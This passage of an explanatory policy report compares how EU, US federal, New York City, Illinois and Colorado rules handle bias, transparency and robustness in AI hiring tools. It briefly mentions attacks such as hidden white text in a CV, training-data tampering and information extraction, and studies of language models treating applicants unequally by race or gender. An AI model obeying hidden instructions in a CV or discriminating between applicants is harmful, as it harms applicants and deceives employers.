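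A separate duty in the same article requires the firm to examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to prevent or reduce them. The two duties address different problems. If the firm trained its tool on a German bank's hiring decisions, the data might not represent people who want to manage French supermarkets. If it trained the tool on the supermarket's own decisions, the data could represent those applicants and still reflect managers' preference for men. Article 10 also specifically mentions feedback loops, which could arise here if the tool's shortlists became next year's training data and a small preference for men grew each year.

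The Act does not specify how to measure bias. The firm must state in its technical documentation which metrics it used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts", so an inspector can see and question those choices.

To compare groups, a company needs to know who belongs to them. EU data protection law restricts the use of especially sensitive data, including ethnic origin, religion and health. Article 10 originally let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus extended this permission to other AI systems and models. According to Orrick's summary of the conditions, the use must be strictly necessary, and the company must first consider whether non-sensitive or synthetic data would do. It must also disguise people's identities, control access, limit sharing and delete the data on time.

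Gender is not on the list of especially sensitive data, so the software firm never needed this permission to compare men with women. It does need it to find out whether the tool marks down applicants from ethnic minorities or those with disabilities. The wider permission also creates no duty to look for bias, so a company outside the high-risk rules can choose not to check. Collecting the data also carries a real risk, since a file of applicants' ethnic origins and health conditions could leak or be misused.

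Article 27 deals with deployers. It requires public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. A city council that wanted to hire staff with the ranking tool would have to describe:

- how, how often and for how long it would use the tool
- which groups the tool was likely to affect, and what harm they might suffer
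- how people would oversee the tool
- what the council would do if the harm occurred, including how it would handle complaints

The council must notify the national authority of the results. But it could write that women risk being ranked unfairly without measuring whether they are.

### NIST's three categories of bias

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, sorts bias by where it comes from. Its 2023 framework names three categories:

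- **Systemic bias** comes from the practices of institutions and society. The supermarket promoted men for years, so more men now have management experience.
- **Computational and statistical bias** comes from data and algorithms. The training data included few women, so the tool predicts their performance less accurately.
- **Human-cognitive bias** comes from how people think and use information. A manager trusts a high ranking without reading the CV.

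NIST notes that all three can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate. The categories are useful because each needs a different remedy. More data about women could improve the tool's predictions, but it wouldn't change who got promoted ten years ago or make the manager read the CV. The AI Act divides the problem in a similar way. Article 10 covers data, and a separate article on human oversight warns about people relying too much on a system's output.

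NIST's framework calls on organisations to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. Like the AI Act, it does not specify how to measure bias or how much is acceptable.

### How New York City measures bias

New York City's Local Law 144 is much narrower. The law, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to choose whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The supermarket, as the employer, would be responsible for the audit even though the software firm built the tool.

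DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that the auditor must compare sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two. The main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that does best. Suppose the tool selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women:

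Men: 40 ÷ 100 = 0.40

Women: 24 ÷ 80 = 0.30

Impact ratio: 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

A ratio of 0.75 fails the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from 1978 US federal guidelines. Under that rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests disparate impact, which means that a practice treats everyone alike on paper but puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.10 and keep using the tool without breaking that law. DCWP confirms that the law "does not require any specific actions" after an audit, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

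The ratio can be misleading when numbers are small. If the tool had selected two more women, the ratio would have been 0.81. Even if the tool gave men and women the same chance, a gap at least as large as the original one would appear about one time in six. The city has set no test of statistical significance for these audits.

The ratio also takes no account of qualifications. One of the two "fair" tools the supermarket could choose ranks everyone by experience and selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.50. The other selects the 30 best men and the 30 best women, a perfect ratio of 1.00. But the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for men and women in employment tests, so the second tool could be illegal.

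### The four-fifths rule is losing federal support

On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded that the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal results regardless of intent.

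The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the Act, plans to withdraw them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC projected in its agenda final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but the commission does not appear to have issued a final rule.

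The worry about pressure has some basis, since an employer that cares only about the ratio could fix the ratio by selecting people based on race or sex. But software has no intentions, so a rule against only intentional discrimination would miss most of the ways a ranking tool can disadvantage women. Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and an agency can't repeal that by withdrawing guidelines. Applicants can still sue, and New York City has its own law against disparate impact.

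### Illinois and Colorado go in opposite directions

Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibit discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and require employers to tell people when they use AI this way (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The ban covers discriminatory effects as well as intentions, and employers may not use postcodes as a stand-in for race. The law doesn't name a statistical measure of discrimination, so the state's human rights authorities and courts will have to decide what counts as proof.

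Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have gone further. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to assess their systems every year. The state delayed the law, then repealed it on 14 May 2026, before those duties applied.

The replacement, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, which would probably include choosing whom to interview. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes its transparency and documentation duties and the rights it gives the people affected. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that the duty to prevent discrimination is gone. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports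 that the impact assessments are gone too, and that only the attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it. The attorney general must finish the detailed rules before then. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) describes the change as a sign that opposition from industry and the Trump administration may be influencing some states. Colorado's ordinary discrimination law still applies, but applicants have to act on it after they have been harmed. The 2024 law would have required companies to try to prevent the harm.

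| Instrument | Main duty on bias | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Provider examines its data and reduces bias | Provider chooses | None |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Some deployers describe who might be harmed | None | None |
| NIST framework | Evaluate bias and document the results (voluntary) | Organisation chooses | None |
| Local Law 144 | Employer publishes a yearly independent audit | Impact ratio | None |
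| Illinois Human Rights Act | Employer must not use AI in a discriminatory way | None named | None named |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Transparency and documentation | None | None |
| Federal guidelines of 1978 | Employer justifies a test that disadvantages a group | Ratio of selection rates | 0.8, as a rule of thumb |

### Why "no bias" is not one requirement

A law that simply required "no bias" would leave a company to choose between measures that conflict. Suppose the supermarket could know which applicants would make good managers. Of 100 men who apply, 50 are suitable, and of 100 women, 20 are, perhaps because the supermarket has given women less experience. The tool makes these selections:

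| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants selected | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unsuitable applicants selected | 10 of 50 | 4 of 80 |
| Share of selected applicants who are suitable | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Share of suitable applicants rejected | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Share of unsuitable applicants selected | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The tool looks fair on two measures. Men and women selected for interview are equally likely to be suitable, and suitable men and women are equally likely to be rejected. But an unsuitable man is four times as likely to get an interview as an unsuitable woman, and the impact ratio is only 0.40.

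Better programming can't remove this gap while the other two measures stay equal. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out the relationship between them:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that is suitable. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of selected people who are suitable. FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of suitable people whom the tool rejects. FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of unsuitable people whom it selects.

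The formula comes from counting people. In a group of N applicants, the tool selects p × (1 − FNR) × N suitable ones. For each of these it also selects (1 − PPV)/PPV unsuitable ones, which is one for every four when PPV is 0.8. Dividing the number of unsuitable people selected by all the unsuitable people in the group, (1 − p) × N, gives the false-positive rate. With PPV at 0.8 and FNR at 0.2, the results are:

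Men, p = 0.5: 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20

Women, p = 0.2: 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05

If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups but p differs, the false-positive rates must also differ unless the tool makes no mistakes. The firm could raise the women's false-positive rate to 0.20 by selecting 16 unsuitable women instead of four, but then only half of the women it selected would be suitable. To equalise selection rates instead, it would have to select 50 women, at least 30 of them unsuitable.

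Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions: a given score should mean the same probability of a positive outcome in each group, the average score of people who turn out positive should be the same in each group, and so should the average score of people who turn out negative. A scoring system can meet all three only if the groups have the same underlying rate of positive outcomes or its predictions are perfect.

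Both papers followed a dispute over COMPAS, software that US courts used to estimate how likely defendants were to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had wrongly rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The developer replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both claims could be true because they relied on different measures and the two groups had different recorded reoffending rates.

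The conflict is smaller when the share of suitable people is similar in each group. If 45 of the 100 women were suitable instead of 20, their false-positive rate would be about 0.16, against 0.20 for men, and many people would accept that gap. The figures for suitability may also be wrong. They usually come from managers' reviews of people already hired. If those managers underrate women, a tool can look equally accurate for both sexes while repeating the managers' mistakes.

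Local Law 144 avoids this problem by comparing only selection or scoring rates. An employer can calculate these without knowing who was suitable, which helps because it never finds out how the people it rejected would have done. However, the audit can't show whether the tool selected suitable people. The AI Act doesn't specify which of these measures to use. That is defensible for a law that covers both exam marking and border control, where mistakes have very different consequences, but legislators could still have chosen a measure for each use.

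### Few employers published an audit

In *Null Compliance* (2024), the best-known study of how Local Law 144 worked in its first months, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. They searched as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct mistakes. They found audit reports from 18 employers, notices about automated tools from 13, and both from only 11.

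The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and 124 of the 391 had no New York jobs on offer when the students looked. Employers could also send the notice directly to applicants, where the students wouldn't have seen it. When an audit is missing, outsiders can't tell whether the employer broke the law or the law didn't apply. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance".

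The city's definition made the uncertainty worse. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If the supermarket gave the tool's ranking 40% of the weight and two other factors 30% each, it would need an audit. If it gave all three equal weight, it probably wouldn't, even though the same software would rank applicants. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

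Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but these audits may give too favorable a picture. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fell below 0.8, and some said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories before the study began, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish.

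An employer with a bad bias audit result has a reason to hide it. Researchers put the maximum penalty for ignoring Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year, while a published impact ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. The law does not protect employers that publish such results.

By September 2024, about 25 companies had filed audits and the city had taken no enforcement action, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Some employers had stopped using AI hiring tools anyway. That might have protected applicants from biased software, but nobody audits the human recruiters who replaced it.

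### The state's audit of the city

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". Auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, and staff sent 75% of them to the wrong place, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Enforcement depends on complaints reaching the city, which received two in those two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology company's summary of the audit.

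The same summary reports that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. So the city was missing possible breaches even when it looked, and the small number of complaints was weak evidence that employers were complying.

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The department has since gained more money and staff, a research and analytics division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*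 (2026) reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws.

The department does not appear to have announced a penalty under Local Law 144. The city has also ordered a study of how algorithmic and automated hiring tools affect employees, under Local Law 25 (New York City Council, *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026). More inspectors could find missing audits, but they couldn't use Local Law 144 to stop an employer from using a tool with a very poor impact ratio.

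### What language models do with job applications

Recent tests of language models show why an audit can quickly go out of date. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly* (2026) tested 14 models in the role of recruiter using paired applications, a method economists use to detect discrimination by employers. The applications in each pair differ in the applicant's apparent race or gender, so a consistent gap in a model's decisions points to unequal treatment. Each model assessed more than 24,000 pairs.

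The direction of the bias changed over time. Among OpenAI's models, one from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, one from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 showed no racial gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while models from 2024 onwards either favoured women or showed no gap. If the software firm replaced the model in its ranking tool, last year's audit could be wrong about which group was disadvantaged.

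These gaps are small, and the newest results are encouraging, but the four-fifths rule would miss even the largest gap. If a model selected 40% of white applicants and 37.88% of otherwise identical Black applicants, the impact ratio would be 0.95. The tool that ranks only by experience, with no data on gender, has a ratio of 0.50. Unequal experience can lower the ratio, and a model can treat applicants unequally and still have a high one. An auditor who wants to find both problems needs paired tests as well as selection rates, but Local Law 144 doesn't require paired tests.

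Another risk arises only when many employers use similar models. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) finds that language models have correlated biases, which make some groups more likely than others to be shut out of jobs altogether. If five employers each selected 40% of men and 30% of women, and made their decisions independently, all five would reject about 8% of men (0.6⁵) and 17% of women. If they all used the same tool and it always gave the same answer, all five would reject the same 60% of men and 70% of women.

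Each employer's impact ratio is 0.75 in both cases, so five separate audits would not show the difference. To detect it, the city would have to compare decisions about the same applicants across employers, and it currently doesn't even collect the published audits in one place.

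## What do the instruments require on transparency?

Outsiders can find bias more easily when they can see how a system works. The AI Act requires different disclosures to the people who encounter an AI system, the organisations that use it, the firms that build on a model, regulators and the public. Regulators can see the most information, but they usually have to request it.

| Who receives it | What they must get | What the company can keep back | Who can check it |
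|---|---|---|---|
| People who encounter AI or its output | A notice or label | How the system works | National authorities; for hidden marks, anyone with a suitable detector |
| Deployers | Instructions, accuracy and known limits | Source code and training data | The deployer, in use; national authorities |
| Firms building on a model | Its abilities, limits and types of training data | Trade secrets | The AI Office |
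| Regulators | Technical documentation, on request | Very little, but officials must keep it confidential | The AI Office, by testing the model |
| The public | A summary of the training data | Trade secrets | The AI Office; outsiders only in part |

### Notices and hidden marks

Article 50 of the Act, most of which has applied since 2 August 2026, is for people who might not realise that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Article 50* page sets out four duties:

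- Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output so that software can detect it.
- Deployers must tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest.

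The exceptions are fairly generous. A newspaper can publish an AI-written article without a label if an editor has reviewed it and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility. The makers of an obviously satirical film can disclose a deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the film. Tools that only help with standard editing don't have to mark their output.

Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Systems launched later had to comply from their first day, although some summaries, including one by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, give the December date for the marking duty as a whole.

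A voluntary code of practice, separate from the one for general-purpose models, describes how to mark and label content. The European Commission has judged the code adequate and reports that it had 266 signatories by 18 November. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the section for providers, although Meta had refused to sign the code for general-purpose models. Amazon, Midjourney and xAI were not on the list. The Commission promises in *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code, but Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) warns that signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

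Text is the hardest content to mark, because a short passage has little room for a hidden pattern and rewriting can remove it. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that in August OpenAI was using digital watermarks and signed file data. It had recently extended them to sound and planned to add text as standards matured, according to the article. The Act already covers text, but it requires marks to work only "as far as this is technically feasible", which gives OpenAI a possible defence.

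It is too early to judge compliance by older systems, whose deadline passed only days ago. Enforcement may be uneven, since it falls largely to national authorities. 高 notes that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline for doing so, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would act as their contact point.

None of this helps the supermarket's applicants, who never talk to the ranking tool or see anything it generates. Another article of the Act will require the supermarket to tell them that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* adds that employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace.

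### Instructions for the supermarket

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" (RGPD, *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*). These requirements take effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*).

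The software firm will have to tell the supermarket what the tool is for, how accurate it is and by what measure, what could make it less accurate, and how managers should oversee it. If the tool works badly on scanned CVs, the firm should mention that in the instructions. The firm must also report how the tool performs for particular groups, but only "when appropriate". A supermarket that wants separate figures for men and women should therefore ask for them in its contract.

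The firm doesn't have to give the supermarket its source code, training data or full technical documentation, though a national authority can demand the documentation and, in limited cases, the source code. The supermarket can compare the instructions with what happens in its own shops, but it will rarely learn whether the applicants it rejected would have been good managers.

### An explanation for a rejected applicant

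Instructions describe how a tool works in general. A rejected applicant is more likely to want to know what happened to their own application, and Article 86 of the Act gives them the right to find out.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page requires deployers to give people "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in certain decisions and of the main elements of those decisions. This right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

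Suppose a woman with three years' experience applies to the supermarket and is rejected. The supermarket might explain that software ranked her 83rd of 200 applicants, that experience counted most, and that managers interviewed only the top 60. If the tool had missed two of her previous jobs, she could point out the mistake. But she wouldn't learn that 40 men and 20 women got interviews. Every rejected woman could receive an accurate explanation without discovering the pattern, so individual explanations can't replace statistics about groups.

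Some systems are also hard to explain well. If a large language model produces the ranking, even the software firm may not know exactly why one CV came above another. The supermarket could still describe the tool's role and the factors it was meant to consider.

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an analysis arguing that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because EU data protection law already contains a similar right. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the same right. But the data protection right mainly covers decisions made solely by software, while Article 86 also covers decisions that a manager bases on a tool's ranking. This broader coverage matters in recruitment, where a person usually makes the final decision.

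Article 86 doesn't settle how much a company can withhold as a trade secret, although it allows for exceptions in other laws. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this question under data protection law in February 2025, in the case of a customer refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

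*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must be good enough to let people challenge a decision. Applicants will probably have to wait to test this, because the right to an explanation depends on the high-risk category, whose rules the Digital Omnibus postponed. The right was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page.

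### Documentation for regulators and software firms

Article 53, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, requires the developer of a general-purpose model to prepare two sets of documents. One set is the technical documentation, which covers the model's design, training data, computing power and energy use, how the developer trained and tested it, and the results. The AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation, and RGPD's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* page confirms that they must keep any trade secrets in it confidential.

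Firms that build on the model get a shorter version without going through a regulator. It covers the model's abilities and limits, its technical requirements, and the type and origin of its training data. The developer can protect its trade secrets here too.

The full documentation includes the developer's methods for detecting bias in its data. The short version leaves them out, and the Act doesn't require the developer to share them with downstream firms such as the one behind the ranking tool. That firm will be responsible for bias in its own tool and may have to test the underlying model for bias without knowing what the developer has already tried.

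The transparency chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice combines both sets of information in one form. The form marks each item as for the AI Office, national authorities or firms building on the model. Signatories must keep each version of the form for ten years after they release the model. They should normally answer a firm's request for further information within 14 days.

Developers of open-source models don't have to prepare either set of documents unless the model poses systemic risk. Steptoe's *Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI models* (2024) explains that this exemption applies only if the licence allows people to use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer publishes its parameters and details of its architecture. Anyone can test such a model, but its parameters don't reveal what data the developer trained it on.

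### The training-data summary

Every provider of a general-purpose model, open-source or not, must publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission issued a compulsory template for the summary in July 2025. Providers must give the approximate amount of each type of data, such as text or images, and say when they stopped collecting it. They must also list the main public datasets, the names of their web crawlers, and the websites that supplied the most scraped content. Slaughter and May's *EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training content* notes that providers can give less detail about data they license.

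The summary is mainly meant to help authors and other rights holders, but it doesn't list individual books because the template also has to protect trade secrets. *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* (Scannell, Moore and Keaveny, 2025) describes the result as transparency "in aggregate" rather than in detail.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, has been checking whether providers comply. In January 2026, the researchers Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, could find only five summaries after an exhaustive search. By 7 August, days after the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule, the lab had found 39. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 by early December and had graded 64 of them on how much they disclose and how useful that information is. Some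 of its grades were:

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

Ten summaries got at least a B+ on both measures, but none came from a leading frontier developer. Pleias and the Swiss project train on openly available data, so they have less reason to fear that disclosure will help competitors or lead to copyright claims.

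*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), which the lab published in August, lists what the summaries left out. No provider named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so nobody could tell which pages they used. Mistral left out the names of its crawlers, which website owners need to block them. Several summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

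By December the lab had also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but didn't have one. They include GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack on Hugging Face. The list is preliminary, and some of the models may not need their own summary. OpenAI has published one for a related model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and AIAL accepts that this might be enough if Sol is based on Luna. Fourteen of the 46 models are Google's, perhaps partly because Google publishes summaries for whole families of models.

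### System cards and published frameworks

The public also gets documents that the AI Act mostly does not cover, such as system cards. A developer publishes a system card with a new model, describing tests of the model's abilities, its risks and the safeguards around it. The developer decides which tests to include and how much detail to give.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and risk summaries, but allows them to remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. In Europe, the Code of Practice requires signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office receives much fuller versions.

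Security is a good reason to withhold some details. A system card shouldn't contain the prompts that got a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. But a developer could usually publish the number of attempts, the success rate and the name of the outside tester without helping anyone make a nerve agent.

### What companies disclose least

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the most detailed measure of public disclosure. "Foundation model" is their term for what the EU calls a general-purpose model. The index scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it and with what effects.

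Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public information. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 89% of them. The companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | 12 |
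| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Not compared here |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 (IBM) | 14 (Midjourney and xAI) |

The fall from 58 to 41 is partly due to a harder test and a different mix of companies. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and several old ones became stricter. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

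Companies were most open about rules for their customers and least open about data, computing power and the effects of their models:

| Subject | Average score |
|---|---|
| Size and make-up of training data | 15% |
| How people use the model | 25% |
| Computing power and energy | 26% |
| Effects of the model | 29% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Release process | 69% |
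| Acceptable use policy | 69% |
| Safeguards for customers | 75% |

Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models. The AI Office can request energy figures under Article 53, so officials may soon know much more about this than the public does.

IBM earned every point for disclosing data and computing power, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none, so Wan and colleagues conclude that the differences mostly reflect each company's choices rather than a need for secrecy. But IBM's example has limits, because IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may value openness more than consumers do, and it spent about $10 million on the model in question. A frontier developer would be revealing the details of a far larger investment to its closest rivals.

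The argument that security justifies withholding information looks weaker. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect model weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for not disclosing information on other indicators. Some of these disclosures were new, prompted by the index's request for the information.

A high score on the index doesn't guarantee legal compliance, either. IBM and Writer are both among the index's top three companies, but AIAL couldn't find training-data summaries for several of IBM's newer Granite models or for two of Writer's models. Both companies may have told Stanford's researchers more than the template asks for without publishing the required summary where a rights holder could find it.

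### Disclosure as evidence

AIAL accuses most providers of trying to "box-tick their way out of actual compliance obligations". Its criticism applies to capability tests as well as training data. Twelve of the 13 companies in the Stanford index published tests of what their models can do, but only two released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. None disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from the model having already seen the answers.

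The main reply is that a company's statements can be used against it later even if nobody has checked them. The Midas Project was able to accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework because OpenAI had published it, and California is citing OpenAI's public assurances about testing in a court case against the company. If a provider's summary omits a dataset that later turns up in a copyright case, the omission could become evidence too.

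But the same legal exposure discourages voluntary disclosure. Only four of the 13 companies in the index tested their models for risks before release and published the results at the time. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could make lawsuits more likely, and that copyright cases discourage companies from describing their data. Companies therefore volunteer the least information where it would be most useful as evidence, which is a good argument for requiring disclosure.

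The number of training-data summaries grew from five to 80, which suggests that requiring them gets developers to publish more. Some of the increase came from developers releasing more models during the year. But in August the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, and by December ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had published them too. The quality of the summaries has not improved as much as their number, and improving it will require officials to read them and be able to compare them with unpublished material.

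According to AIAL, the AI Office is already investigating compliance with the summary requirement. The missing lists of scraped websites would be an easy place to start, since officials can see that a list is missing without testing a model or opening confidential files.

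## What do the instruments require on robustness?

The AI Act will require the software firm to tell the supermarket how robust its ranking tool is, but it sets no level that the tool must reach. Most other instruments leave the level open too. They also use the word "robust" for three different abilities, each of which needs its own kind of test:

- Reliability means working well on ordinary inputs, every time. The tool reads a clean CV correctly and gives it the same score today and tomorrow.
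- Stability means continuing to work when inputs or conditions are unusual. The tool copes with a crooked scan, an odd layout or a database that goes offline.
- Resistance to attack means continuing to work when someone is trying to make the system fail. The tool ignores hidden white text in a CV.

### What Article 15 covers

Article 15 of the AI Act covers all three abilities under different names. A high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout its life, so the article covers reliability as consistent accuracy.

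The Act uses "robustness" mainly to mean stability. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which the firm can achieve with backups or fail-safe plans. If the system keeps learning after it is sold, the firm must also guard against feedback loops.

Resistance to attack comes under cybersecurity rather than robustness. Where appropriate, providers must guard against people who tamper with training data or ready-made parts of a model, design inputs to cause mistakes, or try to extract confidential information. Researchers often call this resistance "adversarial robustness", as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) does. A firm that had tested its tool only on bad scans could therefore truthfully say it had tested for robustness, and a customer could wrongly assume the tests included attacks.

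The Act doesn't define an "appropriate" level of robustness. Its preamble, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) bases its questions to companies on, ties the level to the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The required level should therefore rise as technology improves, but a small firm has to work out for itself what counts as the state of the art in ranking CVs.

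*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds that the EU AI Act's rules on robustness are not specific enough and that nobody yet knows how much detail the planned standards will add. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies shortcomings in the provisions for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Act requires the Commission only to "encourage" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

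The firm will at least have to disclose its results, because its instructions for the supermarket must cover robustness, cybersecurity and their limitations as well as accuracy (*Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs*, 2024).

### What the other instruments cover

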